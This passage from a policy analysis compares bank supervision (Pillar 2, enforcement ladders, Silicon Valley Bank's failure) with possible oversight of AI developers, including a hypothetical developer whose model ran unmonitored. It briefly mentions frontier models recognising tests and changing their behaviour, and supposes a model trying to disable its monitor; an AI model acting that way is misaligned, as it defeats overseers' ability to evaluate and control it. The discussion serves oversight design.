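Pillar 2 covers risks that the minimum capital requirement in Pillar 1 misses. A bank that lends only to hotels is riskier than one that spreads its loans across twenty industries, but Pillar 1 doesn't fully capture the difference. It also leaves out the losses that a bank suffers on long-term, fixed-rate loans when interest rates rise. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory review process* gives both as examples of risks for Pillar 2.

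### How Pillar 2 works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Four key principles* (2019) can be put briefly:

1. Banks should assess how much capital their risks call for, and plan how to keep it at that level.
2. Supervisors should review the assessment and act if it does not satisfy them.
3. Supervisors should expect banks to have more capital than the minimum, and should be able to require it.
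4. Supervisors should intervene early, before a bank's capital falls below what its risks call for.

The bank first lists its important risks, including some that are hard to measure, such as damage to its reputation. It then estimates what it could lose, tests the estimates against a severe downturn, and sets a capital target.

The supervisor then challenges the method as well as the result, asking whether the bank has left out a risk and whether its scenarios are severe enough. It also checks whether managers use the risk figures they reported to set limits and judge each business, because a bank that shows its supervisor one estimate and uses another to run its business probably doesn't believe the first.

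If the supervisor is dissatisfied, it can demand more capital, restrict dividends, monitor the bank more closely or tell it to improve its controls. The Committee warns that capital is no substitute for fixing fundamentally inadequate controls.

In the euro area, the European Central Bank runs this process for the largest banks, usually every year. Its supervisors score each bank's business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity. They then set a binding capital requirement on top of the minimum, along with non-binding guidance on how much more capital the bank should hold in case of a severe downturn. The ECB publishes the binding requirement for each bank but not the guidance.

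Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) makes a similar division. It sets a requirement for risks that Pillar 1 misses or underestimates and, where necessary, a confidential buffer for losses in a severe downturn. The PRA also publishes its own methods for estimating several risks, so it can compare its estimates with the bank's.

### What an add-on costs

Suppose a bank has 100 billion in risk-weighted assets. An 8% minimum requires 8 billion of capital. The supervisor decides that the bank has lent too much to one industry and raises the requirement by 2 percentage points, so the bank needs 10 billion. The extra 2 billion has to come from its owners instead of borrowing.

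Suppose the bank earns 800 million a year on its original 8 billion of capital, a return of 10%, and pays 4% on its debt. It sells 2 billion of new shares and repays 2 billion of debt. Ignoring tax, it saves 80 million a year in interest, so its profit rises to 880 million. But its capital is now 10 billion, so its return falls to 8.8%. It would need to earn another 120 million a year to restore the 10% return.

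A bank that couldn't sell shares would have to either pay no dividends for two and a half years or cut its risk-weighted assets to 80 billion.

The cost to society is smaller than the cost to the bank, because shareholders should accept a somewhat lower return from a safer bank and the public benefits from the lower chance of failure. But a manager whose bonus depends on the return has a strong incentive to argue with the supervisor.

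### Favourable assumptions

The easiest way for the bank to win that argument is to lower its estimate of the risk. Suppose it has lent 40 billion to the industry that worries the supervisor. If 10% of those loans default in a severe recession and the bank loses half of each, it loses 2 billion. If 8% default and it loses 40% of each, it loses 1.28 billion. Both pairs of assumptions could be reasonable, but the more optimistic pair lets the bank hold 720 million less capital.

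A supervisor can ask a bank to justify the assumptions in its risk model, but the bank's staff built the model, know the data better and remember which alternatives they rejected. Even honest staff will often choose the most convenient of several defensible assumptions. In the year before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in its interest-rate model, which made its risk look smaller.

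Pillar 1 has the same weakness, because it lets some banks use their own models to calculate their risk-weighted assets. Regulators responded with a floor, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The figure a bank uses must now be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives 100 billion and the bank's model gives 60 billion, the bank must use 72.5 billion. The floor limits what a bank can gain from favourable assumptions, and nobody has to prove which assumption was wrong. This approach requires a standard formula, and none exists for AI.

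### An AI developer's self-assessment

A supervisor of AI companies could review each company's safety framework, risk reports and safety cases. In a risk report, the company judges how dangerous its current models are and how well its safeguards work. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy must approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on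 the risks that other companies' models already pose.

The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version omits important information. In April, Anthropic also let the trust request a review. Outside reviewers can publish their criticisms, but they cannot overrule the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports as more open than anything other developers provide, but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

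A supervisor with Pillar 2 powers would test the thresholds, the assumptions and the evidence, and Anthropic's documents offer something to question in each.

In February, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, because it would expect the steady trend to continue. A supervisor could ask what would happen if those other factors suddenly went away, for instance when a chip shortage ended.

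In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard must stop. It reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they are more likely to trick the safeguards than to steal the model. But one insider who stole the model and put it online would make it available to large numbers of people. A supervisor could test this assumption by asking how many employees were able to do that.

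Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The tests don't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

A supervisor would be no better able to settle the biological question. A bank supervisor who distrusts an estimate can require more capital as a margin for error without knowing the correct figure, but a supervisor of AI developers would need some other margin.

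### What could replace extra capital

A bank's capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, but more testing, tighter security and slower release do not. Testing can find a weakness, but the company still has to fix it. Security makes theft and sabotage harder, but does not protect against a dangerous model that the company itself releases.

Slower release is the closest substitute for a capital add-on. If only a thousand people can use a model for its first month, an unforeseen fault can cause less damage, and the supervisor can adjust the number of users much as it would adjust the add-on. Slower release gives no protection while the company tests the model or uses it internally, so those stages would require limits on what the model can access inside the company.

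Developers might resist these demands even more than banks resist extra capital. If a new model would bring in $200 million a month, a three-month delay would cost the developer $600 million in revenue, and some customers might choose a competitor and stay with it.

Bank supervisors can also demand internal limits and better controls. An AI supervisor would have to rely on these remedies alone and would have no common unit for judging whether they are enough.

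### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta's proposal, published in July 2026, tries to supply such units for models that companies use internally. It has three measures:

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk** estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Mehta multiplies its training compute by a score from 0 to 1 for autonomy and another for reach, which is the share of systems and users it could affect.
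- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours** counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model. Hours count for more when the testers are independent and have deeper access.
- **The Alignment Robustness Score**, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

In Mehta's worked example, about 400 of a company's researchers use an AI agent called Model X, which can write to a code pipeline that feeds the company's products. All the thresholds are illustrative.

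| Measure | Calculation | Result | Top-tier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at risk, best estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Compute at risk, cautious estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Red-team hours | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | From a set of tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Mehta uses the cautious estimate, which puts Model X in the top tier. In that tier, the model fails both of the other tests. The company must isolate the model from most of its network, cut off the model's access to the code pipeline until an independent audit, and stop giving it new users or tools. The company must also pay for more outside testing.

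#### Can the numbers bear the weight?

The cautious estimate is meant to penalise secrecy. Because the company disclosed only some of the tools Model X can use, Mehta gives autonomy a wide range, from 0.55 to 0.85, and concludes that partial disclosure pushed the model into the top tier. The arithmetic doesn't support this. With autonomy at 0.85 and reach at its best estimate of 0.15, the result is 3.8 × 10²⁵, well below the top-tier threshold. With autonomy at 0.70 and reach at 0.25, it is 5.25 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The uncertainty about reach therefore puts the model in the top tier, and the model would have stayed there if full disclosure of the tools had confirmed the autonomy score of 0.70.

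Reach is also the hardest factor to score. Mehta measures it against the most widely used model in the industry, and 400 researchers are very few compared with a public chatbot's users. Nearly all of the 0.15 score must therefore come from someone's judgment of what the code pipeline could affect.

Another problem is that Mehta measures autonomy against the most autonomous system so far. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's range would halve. Its cautious estimate would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the top tier without having changed. A fixed scale would be better. Mehta's scale moves with the industry, which Mehta considers an advantage, but it would relax the controls on existing models just as the industry became more dangerous.

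The finding on red-team hours is more robust. Mehta multiplies the 1,200 hours spent by the company's own testers by 0.3 because they are not independent. That weight is a guess, but it would have to more than double for Model X to pass. The company could still reach 1,000 weighted hours by adding about 1,400 hours of testing by its own staff alone. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier work, which would make this harder. The formula also omits the testers' skill, which Mehta lists as a factor to weigh, and hours are an awkward unit when AI systems do more of the testing.

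A robustness score could also mislead. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Such a model might score well because it behaves consistently whenever it thinks it is being tested.

Mehta acknowledges that the measures are rough, and that critics could call them "estimates layered on estimates" that give false assurance. Mehta replies that risk weights are imperfect too, and that pilot exercises would either calibrate the measures or show that they fail. But risk weights are based on a long record of loan losses, and AI has no comparable record.

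An examiner could have reached the same decision about Model X without the scores. The model can change code that feeds the company's products, independent government testers have spent only 80 hours on it, and its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. These facts are a good reason to cut off the pipeline. The scores would be useful for comparing companies and making them write down their estimates, but they are not yet good enough to trigger controls automatically.

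### When a company changes its own limits

A bank's capital target is above a legal minimum that the bank cannot change. Most limits in an AI developer's safety framework have no such minimum, so the company can loosen them whenever its board agrees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

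The old promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances.

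Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

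A reviewer should not give all these reasons the same weight. An ambiguous threshold should be made clearer, or treated with caution in the meantime, as Anthropic says it did in doubtful cases. If a developer says a safeguard is impossible, the reviewer could ask independent experts whether that is true. Competition is a real problem, but it is not evidence that a model is safe. A bank supervisor would not lower one bank's requirement because its rivals were lending recklessly.

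But the supervisor could hold the rivals to the same limit, which would remove much of Anthropic's strongest reason for the change. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. Developers in countries without such oversight would remain a problem.

A supervisor, rather than the developer, could also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A bank has a similar reason to choose a low estimate of its losses.

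When a company wants to change a threshold, the supervisor could require it to assess its current models under both the old wording and the new. Anthropic's earlier policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February rewrite removed that threshold and kept only the more demanding one for dramatically faster progress. A supervisor would want to know whether any model was close to the old threshold at the time, because the rewrite would then have removed a duty that was about to take effect.

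Freezing every threshold would be a mistake. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July, and its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. A company should make some revisions like these as it learns more. Companies would also promise less if they could never weaken a promise.

A reasonable compromise would let a company tighten its limits at once but keep the old ones in force while the supervisor examined any loosening. Similarly, European banks need their supervisor's permission to make material changes to the models they use to calculate minimum capital. An AI supervisor would need legal authority to enforce the old limits, if necessary through a formal order. Legislators would also have to set a minimum standard that no company could revise, or a developer could avoid this constraint by writing a weak framework at the start.

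## From a written finding to an enforcement order

Bank supervisors usually respond to a weakness by telling the bank's managers, then increase the pressure if nothing changes. They rarely respond with a formal order. Under the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the agency's manual for its staff, officials should intervene no more than they need to get the problem fixed. They can skip steps in an emergency.

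### The steps

The table gives the usual order. The timings are rough, because much depends on whether the bank cooperates.

| Step | Who decides | Does it bind the bank? | Is it public? | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral comment or written observation | The examiner | No | No | No deadline |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | The examination team, after internal review | Supervisors require a fix, but a court will not enforce it | No | A deadline in the letter, often months away |
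| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | The Federal Reserve's examination team | As for an MRA | No | At once, or by a short deadline |
| Board resolution or memorandum of understanding | Agency officials and the bank's directors | It is a formal promise, but a court will not enforce it | Usually not | Weeks or months to agree |
| Written agreement | The agency and the bank's directors | Yes; a breach can lead to an order or a fine | Generally | Months to negotiate |
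| Cease-and-desist order, or "consent order" if the directors accept it | The agency | Yes, and a federal court can enforce it | Generally | Months by consent, longer if the bank fights it |
| Civil money penalty | The agency | Yes | Generally | Often at the same time as an order |
| Removal of an officer or director | The agency, after a hearing if the person wants one | Yes | Generally | Months, or years if the person fights it |
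| Closure | Usually the authority that chartered the bank | Yes | Yes | Days, once officials decide |

Under the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), each MRA covers a single concern. The examiner describes the concern, its cause, what could happen if the bank does nothing, and the correction expected. The letter also records what managers have promised to do, by when, and who is responsible. Once examiners have checked that the fix works, they must close the MRA.

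The OCC and the FDIC say that a bank must act on an MRA, but that failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe practice. Similarly, breaching a memorandum of understanding does not by itself give the OCC grounds for a cease-and-desist order. The OCC would still have to show an unsafe practice, a substantive violation of law, or a breach of something more formal. Breaching a cease-and-desist order can lead to fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for putting the bank into receivership, in which the FDIC takes it over and winds it down.

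Banks comply with the early steps partly because they fear the later ones. They also want to protect their ratings and get their mergers approved.

Fines depend on the bank's state of mind as well as the harm. The statute, quoted in the Federal Register (2026), allows fines of up to $25,000 a day, before inflation adjustments, for recklessly engaging in an unsafe practice. The practice must also be part of a pattern, cause more than a minimal loss, or benefit whoever did it. The limit is higher for someone who acts knowingly and causes a substantial loss.

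The OCC has a separate process for banks with too little capital. It can set a special minimum for an individual bank and issue a binding capital directive if the bank falls short. Officials must justify keeping the special minimum for more than 18 months.

### Why the middle steps exist

For much of their history, supervisors had only the mildest and most severe measures in this table. Tarullo explains that an early OCC examiner could tell a bank to stop lending imprudently, but had no legal recourse if the bank refused, unless it had also broken the banking statute. The FDIC's original remedy was to end a bank's deposit insurance, which was as drastic as closing it.

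Suppose a bank in 1950 had lent far too much to one property developer. Closing the bank would have cut off credit to everyone else in town, so the examiner would probably have written a stern letter and hoped the bank would comply. The OCC was instructing its examiners on "matters requiring attention" by 1951, long before most of the formal enforcement powers existed.

The 1966 law that introduced cease-and-desist orders also let the agencies remove officials who had broken the law or taken part in unsafe practices with certain harmful results. In 1978 Congress extended the removal power and added fines. An agency could now order the bank to stop lending to the property developer, and could fine directors who ignored the order, while the bank stayed open for its other customers.

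### Prompt corrective action

Supervisors who have milder powers may still not use them. Prompt corrective action, the system Congress created after the savings and loan crisis, therefore requires certain steps as a bank's capital falls. The rules use several ratios, the simplest of which is capital as a share of all assets, without risk weights.

A bank with $100 billion of assets can count as well capitalised if it has $5 billion of capital. Below $4 billion, it is undercapitalised and must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Below $3 billion, the supervisor must take at least one stronger measure, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers. If the bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to $2 billion or less, the supervisor normally has 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship. The supervisor can choose another course,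 but must document why it would work better.

Tying enforcement to capital levels makes it harder for supervisors to delay, but capital often falls only after bad loans or a run have damaged the bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concluded that this system had repeatedly failed to prevent widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund.

GAO favors adding triggers that do not depend on capital, such as heavy exposure to interest rates, loans concentrated in one industry, or poor management. In 2011 it suggested that regulators consider this, according to Reg Report's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023). In 2024 it asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

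Rapid growth is one possible trigger for supervisory action. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% from 2019 to 2021, and those of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend, grew by 134%. The median for 19 similar banks was 33%. A trigger set at 100% would have flagged both banks well before 2023. But it is easy to choose the right threshold in hindsight, and a fast-growing bank may just be good at its job. A false alarm would do less damage if it led to a closer examination than if it stopped the bank from growing.

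### GAO on slow escalation

GAO found that supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time. The Federal Reserve began work on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed about seven months later.

The Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable test for when to recommend enforcement. GAO thought this could have contributed to the delay and recommended clearer criteria. In August 2026, more than two years later, Federal Reserve staff told GAO they were still evaluating the procedures. They had trained examiners to write better findings, which might help a little.

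The FDIC moved sooner, telling examiners in August 2023 to consider escalating any concern that recurred or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. Had that policy been in place, examiners would have had to consider escalating their concerns about Signature as early as 2019. GAO objected that they could still have considered escalation and taken no action. FDIC officials said they intended to make escalation the expected course.

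For its second report, also called *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), GAO interviewed 109 examiners and read documents from 60 institutions. Some FDIC examiners said managers had changed their conclusions without consulting them. GAO recommended that the FDIC require consultation. The FDIC largely agreed and promised new procedures by June 2025, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The FDIC did build a system for tracking its less serious recommendations across banks. GAO found that the OCC generally followed its escalation procedures.

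The same report criticised the Federal Reserve for not finishing a rule that Congress required in a 2010 law. The rule, on fixing problems early at large firms, was to take effect in January 2012. The Federal Reserve replied that its other rules do most of what Congress wanted.

### A limit on growth: Wells Fargo

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve responded to the bank's weak governance with an unusual consent order. The order barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its board's oversight and its risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025.

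A fine for the same failings would have cost Wells Fargo once, whereas the cap cost it more every year. If the bank would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, the cap would have left it with about $100 billion less in assets by the end of the first year and nearly $800 billion less by the end of the seventh. The bank could keep serving its existing customers, but its directors could not treat the cap as a routine expense, and they knew what the bank had to do to have it lifted.

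The cap also had a downside for the public because it limited how much Wells Fargo could lend. In 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Seven years is also a long time to fix a governance problem, and nobody can tell from one case whether the cap sped up the repairs.

This case is useful for AI developers because the Federal Reserve only had to judge that the bank should not grow while its controls were poor. It did not need to predict the next scandal or estimate its cost.

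### The 2026 rule on unsafe practices

The statute lets agencies act against "unsafe or unsound" practices without defining them. When Congress debated the 1966 powers, it relied on a description by John Horne, who headed the agency overseeing savings and loans. He said such practices involved conduct contrary to accepted standards of prudence whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition and a stricter test for MRAs. They adopted both in August 2026, effective 2 November.

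A practice now counts as unsafe only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if it continues, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) when harm is less probable, as long as they could reasonably expect it under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions.

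The agencies can also issue an MRA for a violation of banking law, but they intend to do so only for "substantive" violations, such as repeated breaches or self-dealing by insiders. On the same day, the OCC proposed a further rule on which violations qualify, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

Examiners can still mention lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations". A bank can ignore these, and examiners are not allowed to track its response. Nor can examiners turn an observation into a matter requiring attention (MRA) merely because the bank ignored it, though the underlying weakness can count towards the bank's rating.

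The final rule differs from the proposal most in its treatment of individuals. Under the proposal, a loan officer at a very large bank could have behaved recklessly without meeting the test, because one person's loans would barely affect the bank's finances. That person could then have moved to a small bank and done the same. The agencies therefore kept their old standards for individuals.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes.

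#### The arguments

Supporters complain about paperwork, as critics of the management grade do. One supporter added that examiners had been making policy privately, bank by bank, when agencies should make it through public rules. The OCC expects its banks to save more than $100 million a year because they will have fewer MRAs to answer. It notes that leading consultants charge up to $1,200 an hour to help with them. Banks may also find it easier to appeal a finding now that they have a test to compare it with.

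Opponents argue that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. They also worry that a focus on likely harm draws attention away from unlikely disasters. A practice with a 3% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected cost of $300 million, five times the $60 million expected cost of a practice with a 60% chance of losing $100 million.

The agencies' partial answer is that a practice can qualify because it presents a material risk to the insurance fund, even if it may never harm the bank's finances. Their example is a bank with no adequate backup source of cash. They also refused to define "likely" as a chance above 50% or to set a date by which the harm must occur. This leaves room for judgment but makes the new test less clear than its supporters hoped.

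Both sides cite Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies say that examiners could have issued an MRA throughout 2022, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable. That is probably right, but GAO mainly criticized slow escalation. The new rule sets no deadline for escalation, and it requires stronger evidence for a cease-and-desist order based on an unsafe practice than for the finding that precedes it. Fewer minor findings might leave examiners more time to pursue the serious ones, which is the best reason to think the rule could help.

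The rule would suit AI developers badly because the worst harms they could cause are unlikely but very large, and would fall mainly on other people. A law for AI could instead lower the required probability as the possible harm rises. The bank rule contains a hint of this, because the agencies accept a lower threshold for material harm at larger and riskier banks.

### A ladder for an AI developer

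Suppose examiners visit Alder, the invented developer whose chief executive skipped safety reviews. They compare computing records with monitoring logs and find that 300 employees have been using a new, unreleased model for six weeks. Alder's own policy requires software to monitor everything the model does inside the company. But one research team set up its own way to reach the model, so 40% of sessions went unmonitored, though nobody knows of any harm.

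The examiners could write this up much as the OCC writes an MRA. The concern is the unmonitored use. The cause is that nobody keeps a list of the ways to reach the model. The consequence is that the model could change training code or send out data without anyone noticing. Alder must route all use through the monitor and review the old sessions, and its head of infrastructure promises to do so within 14 days.

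The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Step | What the supervisor requires | Deadline | What moves it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral question | Alder shows who monitors the model | 2 days | Alder cannot account for every session |
| Written finding | Alder monitors all use and reviews past sessions | 14 days | A check finds another unmonitored session, or the review is unfinished |
| Urgent finding | Alder closes the unmonitored route and stops the model from changing code | 3 days | The route stays open, or the problem returns within a year |
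| Directors' undertaking | The directors sign a repair plan and name an executive to carry it out | 10 days | They refuse to sign, or Alder breaks the plan |
| Binding order | Alder adds no users, tools or computing power for this model or any similar one | At once, until an independent test of the monitoring succeeds | Alder breaks the order |
| Fines and removal | Alder pays a daily fine, and any executive who knowingly hid the breach must leave | From the day of the breach | The breach lasts a week or is deliberate |
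| Shutdown | Alder stops all use of the model, and could lose its licence | At once | |

If Alder missed every deadline, it would face a binding order after 29 days, which is fast by banking standards. A developer can train and start using a new model within months, so a process as slow as the one at Silicon Valley Bank might end with an order about a model that nobody uses any more.

The order works like the Wells Fargo cap. Alder's customers would keep the products they already have, and the company could end the freeze by fixing its monitoring. The order covers similar models because Alder could otherwise avoid the freeze by making a small change to the model and renaming it.

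The supervisor should skip most of the steps for some discoveries. If the old sessions showed that the model had tried to disable the monitor, the supervisor should issue a temporary order that day. Bank supervisors can issue such an order before a hearing if, for example, a practice is likely to make the bank insolvent.

The short deadlines might lead Alder's engineers to satisfy the examiners with a hasty patch that breaks a month later, which is why a recurrence within a year escalates the finding. The supervisor would also need enough staff to check the repair on day 14. Otherwise the finding could sit unattended, as findings at banks have.

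### Automatic triggers or discretion

An AI supervisor would have no equivalent of the capital ratio, so it could not base a trigger on how dangerous a company has become. But it could check whether a company missed a deadline, failed to report an incident or left a session unmonitored. These facts are less informative than capital, but they may appear earlier.

Companies would adapt to automatic triggers. If every unmonitored session counted against Alder, its staff might run fewer, longer sessions, or argue about what a session is. A strict trigger could also punish a trivial lapse, such as one employee's ten-minute test, as severely as a month of secret use. An official with discretion can tell these apart, but can also be too patient with a company that keeps promising to finish soon.

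A good compromise is to let supervisors judge how serious a finding is, and make escalation automatic once the company misses the deadline for fixing it. A senior official could stop the escalation, but only by signing a written reason that auditors can read. The law on critically undercapitalised banks works similarly, because supervisors who do not want to close such a bank must document a better plan. FDIC officials were moving in this direction when they spoke of requiring escalation.

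This would not eliminate forbearance. An official who wants to avoid a confrontation could still set a generous deadline at the start, or classify a serious problem as an observation. But a written record would at least let the agency's leaders see a series of such decisions.

### Powers that need a statute

A supervisor could take the first four steps under a voluntary agreement, as long as the developer opened its records and let examiners write findings. But Alder could withdraw as soon as the supervisor asked for something expensive, just as a company can cut back an invited evaluator's access.

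Even the first steps require a legal right to documents and interviews, which a legislature would have to grant the supervisor. Only a statute could give it the power to issue binding orders, impose fines, remove executives or withdraw a licence. The statute would also have to say which findings stay confidential and how a company can appeal. New York's fines are mainly for breaches of written duties, so they would probably not cover Alder's repair plan.

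Removing an executive is the hardest of these powers to justify, because there are few frontier developers and a ban from the industry could end a career. Bank agencies can remove people for unsafe practices as well as for breaking the law. But the conduct must also have certain harmful results or benefit the person, and it must be dishonest or show disregard for the bank's safety. An AI law could begin with the clearest cases, such as lying to examiners or deliberately breaking an order.

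A supervisor's power to issue temporary orders may matter most. A bank has ten days to challenge one in federal court, but the order takes effect in the meantime. If an AI regulator lacked a similar power, a developer could finish a dangerous training run before a hearing was held.

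## What supervisors saw and did at Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors had been writing to Silicon Valley Bank about its weaknesses for years before it failed on 10 March 2023. After the failure, the Federal Reserve released 25 documents, many of them normally confidential, along with a long review of its own mistakes. The Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG), an internal watchdog, published a separate report in September 2023.

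### The bank in numbers

The bank's customers were mostly technology and life-science companies, many of them start-ups living on venture capital. While that money was plentiful, the companies deposited it, and the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Its parent, SVB Financial Group (SVBFG), had about $212 billion of assets at the end, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. The deposits were concentrated in large accounts, and 94% of the money was uninsured. Tarullo notes that the figure for the whole industry was about 45%.

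The bank put much of this money into long-dated Treasury bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. These were very unlikely to default, but a bond's price falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in rates cut its value by roughly 6%. In 2022, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate by three-quarters of a point at four meetings.

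The bank said it would keep most of the bonds until they matured, so the rules did not require it to deduct their fall in price from its capital unless it sold them. It reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022, but at market prices its equity was minus $3 billion, according to a calculation by Andrew Metrick that Tarullo cites. The second figure understates the bank's value if depositors stay, because a bank that pays them little interest earns more as rates rise. If they leave, the bank loses that benefit and has to sell the bonds.

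### Good ratings and fewer hours, 2017–2021

The Federal Reserve's review shows that supervisors gave the bank the same CAMELS ratings five years in a row. They did not lower any of them until August 2022.

| Component | 2017 to 2021 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 2 | 2 |
| Asset quality | 2 | 2 |
| Management | 2 | 3 |
| Earnings | 2 | 2 |
| Liquidity | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 2 |
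| Composite | 2 | 3 |

The letters that came with these ratings were less favourable. In March 2019, supervisors wrote that the bank still had to make "significant efforts" to bring its risk management into line with their guidance. A year later, they told the bank that its independent risk staff lacked authority and resources. They still rated management a 2 both times. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that they did so because the bank was profitable and its weak controls had not yet caused any losses.

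Scheduled supervision hours for Silicon Valley Bank fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. About eight people supervised it, and typically one examiner covered liquidity, interest rates and the bond portfolio. The Federal Reserve's guidelines called for lighter reviews where an earlier rating was good, so the bank's liquidity rating of 1 reduced the work that might have shown the rating was wrong. Examiners also relied on a standard measure of stable funding that excluded only large time deposits and deposits raised through brokers. Most of the bank's deposits were in ordinary accounts, which counted as stable, so its funding looked safe.

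### A new team, 2021–2022

In February 2021 the bank moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. Nobody had planned the transfer, partly because senior officials did not want supervisors to apply large-bank standards early. The new team was supposed to have 20 people but had 15 at the end of 2022.

The team's first major examination, of liquidity, produced six findings in November 2021. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SVBFG Liquidity Planning Target Supervisory Letter* (2021) told the bank to find appropriate data and fix weaknesses in its emergency funding plan. It also criticised how the bank grouped its deposits when planning for withdrawals. These were basic failings at a bank of any size. But the examination covered how the bank managed liquidity, not how much cash it could raise.

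That autumn the team considered giving the parent company a Deficient-1 rating for governance. The previous team had rated it satisfactory only months earlier, and officials in San Francisco and Washington decided there was not yet enough evidence to reverse that rating. Federal Reserve staff in Washington let the team postpone the ratings by six months.

The bank had intermittently breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 it changed how it calculated that risk by assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer. Longer-lasting deposits are a better match for long-dated bonds, so the new assumption reduced the mismatch on paper. Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose.

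The chief risk officer left that month, after supervisors and the bank had concluded that the job needed someone with large-bank experience. The bank did not fill the post until December. The law requires large banks to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because the bank was searching for one.

On 31 May, supervisors issued three urgent findings: the directors did not oversee risk adequately, the risk-management programme was ineffective, and the internal auditors did not challenge management enough. The bank had 90 days to respond.

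In July a new rule began requiring the bank to keep enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in its own stress test, and it did not have enough. Supervisors accepted management's description of the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall broke the rule and should have led to an urgent finding. The bank failed the test repeatedly and switched to less cautious assumptions in this model too.

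Supervisors finally issued the downgrades on 17 August. The parent received its Deficient-1 for governance, but its liquidity grade was still satisfactory and its capital grade was the highest available. Supervisors confirmed the capital grade in October.

### The last seven months

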